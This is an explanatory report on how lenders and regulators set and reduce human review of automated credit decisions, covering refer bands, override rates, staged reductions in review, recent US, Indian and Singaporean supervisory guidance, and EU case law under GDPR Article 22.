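# How human oversight of automated credit decisions should change as the models mature

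## How automated credit decisions are made and where people check them

In an automated credit decision, software uses data about the applicant to approve, price or decline a loan. The software relies on a credit model, a statistical formula or machine-learning program that estimates how likely the loan is to go unpaid, which lenders call the probability of default. Lenders use credit models for credit cards, car finance, personal loans, mortgages and small-business loans, and did so long before the current interest in AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises US national banks, wrote in a bulletin to them that the first scoring models dated back more than 50 years.

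Before credit scoring, a loan officer read each application and judged it against the lender's guidelines. Some lenders still work this way because their portfolio is small or an automated system costs too much, according to *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for credit card examiners. The chapter's text dates from March 2007. Lenders have a financial reason to automate small loans, since deciding every personal or small-business loan by hand can use up much of what the lender earns on it, according to a World Bank Group note cited in EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt’s lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026). Upstart, a US marketplace that connects borrowers with banks and credit unions, said 91% of its loans were fully automated in the third quarter of 2025, as PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations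 Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reported. That figure covers only loans made, so it doesn't show how many declined applicants had a person look at their case.

Lenders therefore have to choose how many decisions a person still checks, and whether that number should fall as a model builds a good record. A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a month and approves 6,000. It expects 3% of the approved loans to default within 12 months, or 180 defaults from each month's lending. A full case review, in which a person examines one application, takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every application would take about 3,333 hours a month, the work of about 24 people at 140 hours each. Each increase of ten percentage points in the review rate, the share of decisions that receive case review, adds about 333 hours of work a month.

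### One application, from form to repayment

The applicant fills in a form with details such as income, employment and address. The lender checks the applicant's identity and buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' payment histories. Errors can enter at this stage without anyone making an obvious mistake. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), another chapter of the 2007 manual, gives the example of a card issuer that does not report a customer's credit limit. The bureau's model may then substitute the customer's highest past balance for the limit. This makes the customer appear to be using more of the available credit than they are, and the score falls.

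The credit model turns these data into a score. A traditional scorecard assigns points to each possible answer for a characteristic, such as time with current employer, and adds up the applicant's points. A modeller sets the points by comparing past accounts that went well with those that went badly. The FDIC puts the usual minimum at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller has to infer how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

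A score by itself only ranks people. Calibration ties it to a default rate, and the FDIC describes scales on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds. Suppose that at a score of 600 there are 20 good borrowers for every bad one, and that each further 20 points double this ratio. Then:

odds of repayment = 20 × 2^((score − 600) / 20)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + odds of repayment)

A score of 600 corresponds to a probability of default of about 4.8%, a score of 620 to 2.4% and a score of 640 to 1.2%.

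The lender then sets a cutoff and declines applicants who score below it. A lower cutoff brings in more borrowers and more losses, and the lender picks the balance it wants. If the example lender sets its cutoff at 600, the applicants it only just approves have a default probability near 4.8%, against 3% for approved applicants as a group. These are also the applicants for whom a small error in the score can change the decision.

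Many lenders therefore set a refer band around the cutoff, a range of scores in which the system sends the application to a person. The system approves applications above the band and declines those below it. A band from 590 to 610 on the scale above would cover default probabilities from roughly 6.6% down to 3.4%. Rules can also send a case to a person whatever the score, for instance when the credit report shows a bankruptcy.

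The lender then informs the applicant. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs the notice sent after a refusal. When the regulation requires a statement of reasons, the lender must give the specific principal reasons, as Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) explains, and a model that cannot supply them creates a compliance problem. The same article describes a Colorado law, effective January 1, 2027, that gives individuals rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review of automated lending decisions, within statutory limits.

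Repayment is the last stage and by far the longest. A lender often waits 12 to 24 months, a period called the outcome window, before it counts a loan as good or bad, and it never learns how the applicants it declined would have repaid. Even two years may be too short to know a loan's final return. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) shows that in mid-2026 the company was still forecasting final returns on personal loans made in 2023 and early 2024, and expected those returns to miss the targets it set when it made the loans.

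### Where a person can act

People can enter this process at six points.

| Point of human action | When it happens | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Before any decision takes effect | That applicant's outcome |
| Review of referred cases | Before the decision, for scores in the refer band or files that meet a referral rule | That applicant's outcome |
| Sampling afterwards | Days or weeks after the decision | The handling of later cases, and sometimes a correction for that applicant |
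| Appeal | After a decline, when the applicant asks | That applicant's outcome |
| Portfolio monitoring | At regular intervals | The cutoff, the refer band or the model's continued use |
| Validation | Before launch and periodically afterwards | Whether the lender uses the model, and within what limits |

The first four are forms of case review. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve every decision before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system decides alone while a person watches and can intervene. A lender with a refer band mixes the two, since a person must decide the referred applications and the system decides the rest alone.

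Monitoring and validation are forms of system-level oversight, in which people examine the model's behaviour over many decisions. Monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected as applicants and the economy change. Validation tests the model's design and compares its forecasts with what borrowers actually did. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that the people doing this work need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

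Case review and system-level oversight catch different errors. In an FDIC example, the bureau's chart predicts that one in 20 accounts at a given score will go bad, but the bank is seeing five. That is a serious calibration failure, but 15 of the 20 borrowers are still paying, and a reviewer reading their applications one at a time would have little reason to suspect it. The bank can find it only by counting the bad accounts. Case review is better suited to an error such as someone else's unpaid debt appearing on an applicant's credit report. One wrong refusal among the example lender's 4,000 monthly declines will not show up in any portfolio statistic, but a person with the file and the applicant's explanation can correct it in 20 minutes. Adding staff to one kind of oversight is therefore a poor substitute for the other, whatever the model's record.

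### Overrides

Lenders call it an override when a reviewer reverses the model's decision. A low-side override approves an applicant who failed the cutoff, and a high-side override declines one who passed. The FDIC classifies overrides by the reason for them. An informational override is based on something the reviewer knows that the score doesn't include. A policy override follows a special rule the lender has for that type of application. An intuitional override is based only on the reviewer's judgment.

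Lenders calculate override rates in the two directions using different groups of applicants. Suppose that in one month 6,250 of the example lender's applicants pass the cutoff and reviewers decline 400 of them, while 3,750 fail and reviewers approve 150, leaving the usual 6,000 approvals. The high-side override rate is 400 out of 6,250, or 6.4%, the low-side rate is 150 out of 3,750, or 4%, and the overall rate is 550 out of 10,000, or 5.5%. The lender can calculate these rates only if the system records a provisional decision on every referred case. If the system only marks a case "refer", the reviewer has no decision to override, and the lender cannot later compare the system's judgment with the reviewer's.

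Supervisors have long been wary of overrides. The FDIC's view is that a high volume of them amounts to having no cutoff at all and makes it hard to tell whether the scoring system works. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* acknowledges that overrides can widen access to credit, but treats frequent use as a sign that the scoring system does not fit the lender's policies, and warns that the way lenders use them could result in unlawful discrimination. The FDIC does allow for a temporary rise in overrides when a bank moves to a new scoring system, until staff are reasonably confident in it. Examiners' guidance in 2007 therefore already included the idea that people should intervene more when a model is unfamiliar and less later, well before the current debate about AI.

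### Scorecards, retrained models and agents

A fixed scorecard keeps the same points until the lender replaces it, so the lender can use repayment on loans made in the first month and the thirtieth to test the same formula. Anyone with the table of points can recompute a score by hand.

Machine-learning models find more complicated patterns, and lenders can retrain them on newer data. A common type is gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported AI uses, in credit and elsewhere. Retraining keeps the model close to current conditions, but it also produces a new version, and the results of loans scored by the old version are only indirect evidence about the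 new one.

Generative systems write text and summarise documents, and agentic systems carry out a series of tasks with limited human involvement. So far, lenders mostly use them to gather bank statements, extract figures and draft credit memos. But a tool bought for this preparatory work can come to influence credit decisions without anyone intending it. Legal 500 describes a bank that buys a tool to enter financial statements into its systems. The tool then starts flagging loan conditions at risk of breach, and later drafts parts of the credit memo. Eventually its output affects risk ratings, although nobody has updated the credit policy or validated the tool for that purpose. A person still signs every decision, but much of the judgment now happens before the decision reaches them.

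Few firms let AI agents make the decision. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given them broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to perform tasks such as approving customer outcomes. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings describe only the 105 firms that responded in full, not the whole sector. The Egyptian fintech Klivvr, however, expects to let agents make underwriting decisions without human approval soon, EnterpriseAM reports. US bank supervisors have left generative and agentic AI out of their current model guidance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), so experience with scorecards does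 not necessarily apply to agents.

### What "mature" can mean

People who call a credit model mature may mean that the lender has used it for a long time, that many of its loans have reached a known outcome, that it has come through a recession, or that nobody has changed it. A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Suppose the example lender's model has run for 18 months, scoring 180,000 applications and producing 108,000 loans. Only the 36,000 loans from the first six months have completed a 12-month outcome window, with about 1,080 defaults if the forecast was right. If the lender retrained the model at the end of month ten, the version now in use has produced 48,000 loans, and none of them has completed its window.

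A model can be in use for years and have hundreds of thousands of known outcomes without any evidence of how it performs in a downturn. The FDIC points out that a model built on data from years of economic growth may predict badly in a recession, partly because borrowers who run short of money may pay their secured debts first and their credit cards last.

A model's track record is also not enough if the lender keeps the same version but uses it differently. In the 1990s, OCC examiners found, among other faults, that banks had applied scoring models to products or regions the models weren't developed for, without checking that they still worked. A track record is therefore most useful when defined narrowly, as the decisions made by one version of a model, in one use, whose outcomes the lender knows.

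Suppose the example lender has such a record and it is good. Some would cut the review rate in planned steps as more loan outcomes become known. Others would keep a person available to the applicant however accurate the model becomes, because they value the review for more than its effect on default rates. A third group would move staff from reviewing single loans to overseeing the system as a whole. A fourth would watch the model more closely, because people tend to stop checking a model that has done well. These groups disagree about whether good results on past loans are a strong enough reason to stop having a person examine new ones and, if so, how far the lender should cut reviews and what should make it reverse the cut.

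## The case for reducing review as evidence accumulates

A step-down is a planned cut in the review rate, or in the depth of each review, that a lender justifies with evidence about the model. The first argument for a step-down is cost. Reading every file takes the example lender about 3,333 hours a month, the work of 24 people. Reading a random 5% sample, or 500 files, takes about 167 hours, a little more than one person's work. At $40 per reviewer hour, full review costs about $133,000 a month and the sample costs about $6,700.

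If the lender loses $3,000 on each default, reviewers must prevent about 42 defaults a month to cover the extra $127,000 cost of full review, without turning away people who would have repaid. That is nearly a quarter of the 180 defaults the lender expects. This calculation leaves out the wrong refusals that full review would also correct, which affect applicants more than the lender's finances.

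Reviewers also have very little to find in most files. On the scale used earlier, one borrower in 21 defaults at a score of 600 and one in 641 at a score of 700. At 20 minutes a file, a reviewer reads for about seven hours at 600 before reaching one future default, and about 214 hours at 700, and may not recognise it. Supporters of a step-down would therefore concentrate review near the cutoff. This argument depends on good calibration, because a lender whose high scorers default more often than predicted would be reviewing the wrong files.

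Delay harms applicants. The lender's 24 reviewers work 3,360 hours a month, and current applications take up nearly all of that time. If applications rise by a fifth, to 12,000, reviewing them will take 4,000 hours, and 1,920 files will still be waiting at the end of the month. Some will belong to people who need a car to get to work, or to small firms with wages to pay, whom the model would have approved in seconds. The lender could still review every file on time if reviewers spent just under 17 minutes on each instead of 20, but the reviews would be less thorough.

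Supporters add that older methods make mistakes too. In the speech *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024), then acting head of the OCC, said a bank's chief executive had told him about a study of applicants refused a credit card under the bank's standard methods. The bank's staff concluded that an AI model could safely approve a significant portion of them. India's central bank governor, Sanjay Malhotra, has also said that AI can approve loans people would have turned down (TechRadar, *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*). The American bank's finding was only an estimate. The bank also could not easily explain the AI model's decisions, and Hsu doubted that wider access to credit made up for that.

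### A staged path

A lender can reduce human review in stages and stop at any stage. The table assumes that people currently decide every application and that 15% of scores fall in the refer band.

| Stage | Who decides | Files people read each month | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running without effect | People, while the model produces scores that nobody acts on | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| 2. Approval of each decision | A person, who sees the model's recommendation | 10,000 | 3,333 |
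| 3. Refer band | A person inside the band, the model outside it | 1,500 | 500 |
| 4. Sampling afterwards | The model | 500 | 167 |
| 5. Monitoring | The model | Appeals only | Time for appeals and monitoring |

In a speech, Hsu similarly proposed putting a gate between phases of AI adoption in banking and choosing its position in advance, because competition makes it very hard to judge in the moment when growth should pause. Hsu expected AI to progress from input to co-pilot to agent, just as computers first gave securities traders information, then helped them trade faster, and finally traded on their behalf under programmed instructions. Hsu also expected the dangers of weak controls to rise steeply at each step, and cited derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis and crypto before its 2022 collapse as markets where growth had outrun controls. A bank would open a gate once it had proper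 controls and had settled who was accountable. Hsu did not mention a period of accurate results as a condition.

A lender following the staged path needs evidence about the model as well, and it needs different evidence at each gate.

The lender needs to have the model validated before it influences any decision. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, says validation generally comes before first use. Validation covers the model's design and its results on data the modellers did not use to build it, including data from other periods. Running the model on live applications without letting it affect decisions also tests how it handles problems such as missing fields and mistyped incomes. A US lender also has to check at this stage that it can get specific reasons for refusal from the model.

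Passing the gate between the second and third stages saves the most staff time, about 2,833 hours a month. The relevant evidence is what the agencies call outcomes analysis, a comparison of the model's predictions with what borrowers then did, judged against thresholds the bank has already set. If the example lender starts running its model in January, it has to wait until the middle of the following year for 36,000 loans to complete a 12-month outcome window. By then its staff will have spent 60,000 hours on review. A lender unwilling to wait could make a smaller cut in review based on early missed payments, and the size of that cut would depend on how much a few months of data can prove.

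While people review every decision, a lender's results reflect the combined performance of the model and the reviewers. If reviewers decline 400 applicants a month whom the model would have approved, and one in ten of them would have defaulted, the model alone would have produced 40 more defaults a month than the lender's records show. Before withdrawing reviewers, the lender can measure the model's own performance by letting its decision stand in a small random share of cases.

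At the fourth stage, people see a file only after the applicant has received the money or been refused, so the lender also needs evidence that it can stop the model and repair the damage. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the OCC suggests that banks document and test how they would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and compensate customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The lender should review results in the old refer band separately, because the model has never decided those cases alone.

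Few errors in the samples might then justify the fifth and last stage. But that stage saves only 167 hours a month, and the lender gives up its one regular check on individual files. The OCC says monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance, but monitoring is still a poor way to find an error in one applicant's file. For a lender of this size, the savings look too small to be worth the risk.

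### The US guidance of April 2026

The joint guidance (SR 26-2 at the Fed) applies to scorecards and to machine-learning models such as gradient boosting. It replaces the agencies' 2011 guidance, and the OCC (2026) withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. Its main principle is that more material models should get more comprehensive and rigorous oversight. Materiality depends on a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. If a model is immaterial, the bank may need only to list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

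A model that decides all of a lender's applications is material, and it can become more so if it performs well. If good results lead the example lender to double its lending, the model's exposure doubles too. Under the agencies' principle, the lender should then validate and monitor the model at least as carefully as before, however good its record. It can meet this requirement for system-level oversight and still review fewer individual cases.

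The agencies come closest to linking control with evidence when they discuss urgent business needs. In such cases, a bank may sometimes use a model before it has finished validating it, but sound practice is to limit the model's use or monitor its performance more closely. Supporters of reducing review can reasonably infer that the bank may relax these extra controls once it has the evidence.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, so it sets no review rate, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. They consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI because those systems are new and changing quickly.

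### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed the excluded systems on November 4, 2026, in a framework for its examiners, published with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC says a bank's controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. It suggests classifying uses by those consequences, by how much authority the bank delegates, and by the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

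The framework has four illustrative tiers. *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the profile and examples for each. The table below shows the examples closest to lending.

| Tier | Typical profile | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly and at least partly autonomously, with high impact and little or no chance of reversal | Real-time credit decisioning |
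| 2. High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, with a human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting |
| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with reversible results | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4. Low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data, and stays under full human control | General productivity tools |

Removing human reviewers from an AI system's decisions tends to move the system up this table. A tool that prepares material for a loan officer may belong in the third tier, but the same technology approving loans on the spot belongs in the first. For higher-consequence uses, the OCC suggests more direct human oversight and stronger testing, validation and resilience measures. Part of what a lender saves on reviewers at each step would therefore go to other controls. However, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues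 AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC attaches no fixed controls to the tiers and doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. The framework is also aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, so lenders can infer little from the first-tier label about a conventional scorecard that gives instant answers.

The OCC's view of meaningful review supports the case for a step-down. Greenberg Traurig reports that reviewers may need enough skill, information, capacity and authority to change or stop the system's actions, and that approving cases in high volume may undermine the review. Crowell & Moring quotes the framework's phrase for this failure, "a nominal click". If the example lender had five reviewers and required them to approve all 10,000 applications, each file would get about four minutes, and the reviewers would lack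 capacity in the OCC's sense, however skilled they were. If they reviewed only 2,000 files, each would get about 21 minutes.

Examiners are also unlikely to penalise a bank just for reviewing fewer cases. Under standards that took effect on November 2, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can formally demand that a bank correct a problem (a "matter requiring attention") only if the bank has actually violated banking-related law or engaged in an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring points out that departing from the framework alone does not meet that standard. A bank may still have trouble if its own risk assessment relied on reviewers and it can't show how they intervened.

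### India and Singapore

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) reached a similar position by softening a stricter draft. Outlook Business' *Why RBI Wants Banks to Put Tighter Checks on AI Use* reports that in June 2026 the RBI proposed mandatory human oversight of AI in automated decisions and a "kill switch" to shut a model down. The final text, published on December 3, is guidance with no timetable. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the RBI declined to set uniform standards for human oversight or kill switches, and told lenders to apply the principles in proportion to the model, its use and its risk tier.

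People must still be able to intervene, override, suspend or deactivate an AI model under the final principles. *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that lenders should also guard against reviewers' over-reliance on automated results and decision fatigue, and reassess each model's risk tier at least once a year. The annual reassessment is a natural time for an Indian lender to decide whether to reduce review. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the RBI added further safeguards, including human oversight and output checks, for models that generate content or take actions. Indian lenders therefore have more freedom to reduce review of a scorecard than of an agent.

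The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, has gone further in naming credit as a sensitive use. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) proposed that institutions rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026. Under them, institutions consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they have given the system, and credit decisions call for more stringent scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

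None of these expectations applies yet. Institutions should meet the first group, on governance and risk assessment, from October 2027, and the rest, including those on testing, monitoring and human control, by October 2028. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance about AI agents. A Singaporean lender now planning to reduce human review therefore has about two years to assemble the evidence for doing so.

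### How far lenders have already gone

Some lenders using conventional models reached the later stages of the path long before regulators wrote these documents. The clearest company figure is from Upstart, where 91% of loans are fully automated. At the example lender, the same share would leave people involved in 540 of the 6,000 monthly loans. The figure is good evidence that lending on this scale is practical with few people, but weaker evidence that the lending is sound, because Upstart expects some of its older loans to miss their return targets.

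The 2026 survey of UK firms showed that lenders have been much more cautious with agents. Firms at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) had mixed views on whether the current level of caution was optimal or inevitable. Possible causes include a shortage of people with AI skills and the wish to prove compliance to supervisors. Several participants also thought that traditional validation, which focuses on how a model turns inputs into outputs, could not continue in its present form as generative and agentic systems spread.

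Case review may come under the same pressure. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' view that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents. Lenders therefore run some risk of cutting review because their staff cannot keep up with the work, and of gathering evidence about the model only later or never. Hsu's advice to set the gates in advance was meant for that situation.

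### Whether consequences outweigh the record

A serious objection to reducing review comes from the regulators' own documents. Morrison Foerster's list of the factors the OCC suggests for classifying a use includes the consequence of the decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers, the system's autonomy and how well the bank can explain its output, but not past accuracy. MAS also starts from consequences and autonomy. A wrong refusal harms the applicant as much in a model's fifth year as in its first, so on this view a good record does not weaken the main reason for human review.

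Supporters can answer that the harm a lender should expect depends on frequency as well as severity:

expected harm = decisions the model makes alone × chance that a decision is wrong × average harm from a wrong decision

Suppose the model decides 8,500 applications a month without human review and gets 0.5% of them wrong, or 42.5 on average. If the average error does $300 of harm, as it might with small credit lines, the total is $12,750 a month. If it does $10,000 of harm, as it might with large loans, the total is $425,000. If the lender concludes from a longer record that the true error rate is half as high, both totals halve, but the total for large loans is still about 17 times the original total for small credit lines. The longer record is therefore a good reason to reduce review of small credit lines, but a much weaker reason to reduce review of large loans.

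The OCC's supervisory framework refers to a "graduated control model". The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) infers from the framework that lighter controls may be appropriate where failure would do little harm, though the OCC's own wording is looser. Lenders can also reduce the harm from errors by offering a quick, well-staffed appeals process, which makes wrong refusals easier to reverse, and by setting low initial credit limits, which reduce the loss from wrong approvals.

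Accumulated evidence is a weaker reason to reduce review of generative and agentic systems. The National Law Review's account of the framework notes that conventional validation may not be enough for them, because they can give different outputs to similar inputs and a vendor can change the underlying model. A record of past results may then describe a system no longer in use. A system could also be accurate for years without being explainable. Explainability is one of the OCC's scoring factors, and the test is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a notice of refusal, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

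For a conventional model, consequences should limit how far a lender goes along the staged path, and the model's record should determine how soon it gets there. The example lender might keep a person on 1,500 files a month, consisting of scores near the cutoff and large loans. Of the remaining applicants, about 5,500 pass and 3,000 fail. The lender could review 2% of these approvals and 10% of these refusals afterwards, sampling refusals more heavily because there will never be repayment data to identify the wrong ones. At 20 minutes a file, the total of 1,910 files would take about 637 hours a month, which five reviewers could handle. They would also read some refusals that the applicants had never thought to appeal.

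## The case for keeping a person available however good the model is

A lender would keep the five reviewers in that example because they find errors, and could let them go once they found too few. Some critics of automated lending reject this reasoning. They argue that a lender owes certain things to anyone it refuses, including a hearing and an explanation, however accurate its model is.

A lender using an accurate model will still refuse many applicants who would have repaid, so the model's accuracy is not a complete answer to a refused applicant's complaint. On the scale used earlier, applicants who score 590 have a 6.6% probability of default. If the lender refuses 15 of them, about 14 would have repaid. The model was still accurate, because it predicted about one default among the 15. It grouped each applicant with people who had similar data, and the lender refused the whole group.

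Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personal Data as a Human Right* that human dignity cannot be reduced to calculation. They want fixed limits on high-stakes automation that would apply even if a person consented to it. They include credit among the areas where they see opaque scoring controlling people's access.

A lender could have a person examine every file, or look again only when an applicant asks. Examining every file takes far more staff time, so it matters which policy the arguments support.

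### What each ground requires

One reason to keep a person available is to give applicants a chance to be heard. An applicant may have missed payments during an illness that is now over, or may start a better-paid job next month, and the application form may have no place for either fact. A reviewer who reads all 10,000 files without contacting anyone doesn't give applicants that chance, but review on request does, because it starts with what the applicant wants to add.

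Giving reasons may not require a reviewer. Software can list the characteristics on which an applicant lost the most points, and if the list is accurate, the applicant learns why the lender refused. A person becomes useful when the applicant doesn't understand the list or disputes it.

Correcting wrong data also depends on the applicant. If someone else's unpaid debt appears on a credit report, a reviewer with the same report as the model usually cannot tell whose debt it is. Suppose 80 of the lender's 4,000 monthly refusals are based on wrong data. If 5% of refused applicants ask for a review, whether or not their data are wrong, the lender will correct about four of the 80. If the refusal notice shows the data that counted against the applicant, and half of the 80 recognise the mistake and ask, it will correct 40. Staff would need 1,333 hours a month to read every refusal and could still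 miss most of these errors.

Review on request misses some errors because applicants have no reason to ask for it. A borrower who pays a higher interest rate because of a mistake in a bureau's records has still received the loan, and may never suspect a mistake. The lender can reduce this problem by showing approved borrowers the data used to price their loans.

An executive who can change or stop the model is better placed to answer for its faults than the reviewers who sign individual files. If 24 reviewers each sign about 417 decisions a month and the model has a fault that affects thousands of applicants, none of the reviewers caused the fault or can repair it. Requiring a signature on every file may even make it harder to establish who was responsible.

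These practical grounds therefore support review on request, backed by a clear notice and a named person in charge. Only the dignity argument, taken as a ban on letting a machine decide, supports a human decision in every case. It would also rule out instant approvals that applicants welcome. A lender would satisfy it only if its reviewers really made the decisions, which is now the deciding question in European law.

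### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

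Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises such decisions must include its own protections.

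The main ruling on credit scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau in the case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for her data and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

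The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low. A narrower reading would have left a gap in applicants' protection. The bureau could have withheld an explanation because it made no decision, and the bank could not have supplied one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

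The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break it even if no applicant complains. The lender needs one of the three grounds before it automates, and cannot wait for objections and then add a reviewer.

### When a reviewer no longer counts

SCHUFA concerned a credit bureau's score, and the Court did not settle how much a lender's own reviewer must do to keep a decision outside Article 22. But the Court's reasoning is hard to confine to bureaus. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks where people took part in the process but followed the score for almost all decisions. If that makes a bureau's score a solely automated decision, a lender whose staff follow its own model as closely has a weak argument that its decisions fall outside Article 22.

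In the earlier example, reviewers approved 150 of the 3,750 applicants who failed the cutoff and refused the other 96%, as the model recommended. A court might call that "almost all cases", but the agreement rate alone is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer working with a good model would also agree with most of its refusals. The lender would do better to keep records of what reviewers saw, how long they spent, whether they had authority to depart from the score, and their reasons when they did.

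As a lender's model improves, reviewers find fewer reasons to reverse it, and their work looks less meaningful to an outsider. If the lender cut the review time per file from 20 minutes to two, its decisions would probably become solely automated in law, even though it would still report a review rate of 100%.

The table applies this reasoning to the example lender.

| Arrangement | Likely position under Article 22 | Solely automated decisions a month |
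|---|---|---|
| A person examines each file and can depart from the score | Outside it | None |
| A person signs each decision but almost always follows the score | Probably inside it | Up to 10,000 |
| A person decides in the refer band, the model elsewhere | Inside it for applications outside the band | 8,500 |
| A person samples files after the decision | Inside it | 10,000 |

Once decisions fall under Article 22, the lender must tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. None of these duties depends on the model's error rate. A European lender following the staged path should therefore settle its legal ground and appeals process before it passes the gate to the refer band, where most decisions no longer have a human reviewer.

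Lenders would most naturally rely on the contract exception, but its scope is open to dispute, because automation may not be "necessary" for a loan contract if a loan officer could have made the same decision. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove this doubt by allowing automated decisions under the exception even where a person could have decided. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop this change to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the move.

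The governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The proposal could still change before it becomes law, and until then lenders have to work with Article 22 as the Court interprets it.

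### What an explanation must contain

A right to contest a refusal is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. The Court addressed this in 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

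The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The company must provide this explanation even if the system is complex. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

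The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose the example lender refuses an applicant and explains that it would have approved the loan if her card balances had been below €2,000 instead of €3,500. If her balances are really €1,200, she can see that the lender used wrong data, and she knows which statement to send. She would have learned much less from the formula. A lender can easily produce this kind of explanation from a scorecard. With gradient boosting, it needs extra software to search for changes that would reverse the decision, and it should check that a real applicant could make them.

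A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when a business secret was at stake.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR's right to human intervention applies only when a decision is solely automated, which gives lenders a reason to argue that their reviewers play a real part in decisions. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, largely removes this incentive. Its Article 18 applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it also covers a lender that has a person approve every loan after seeing an automated score.

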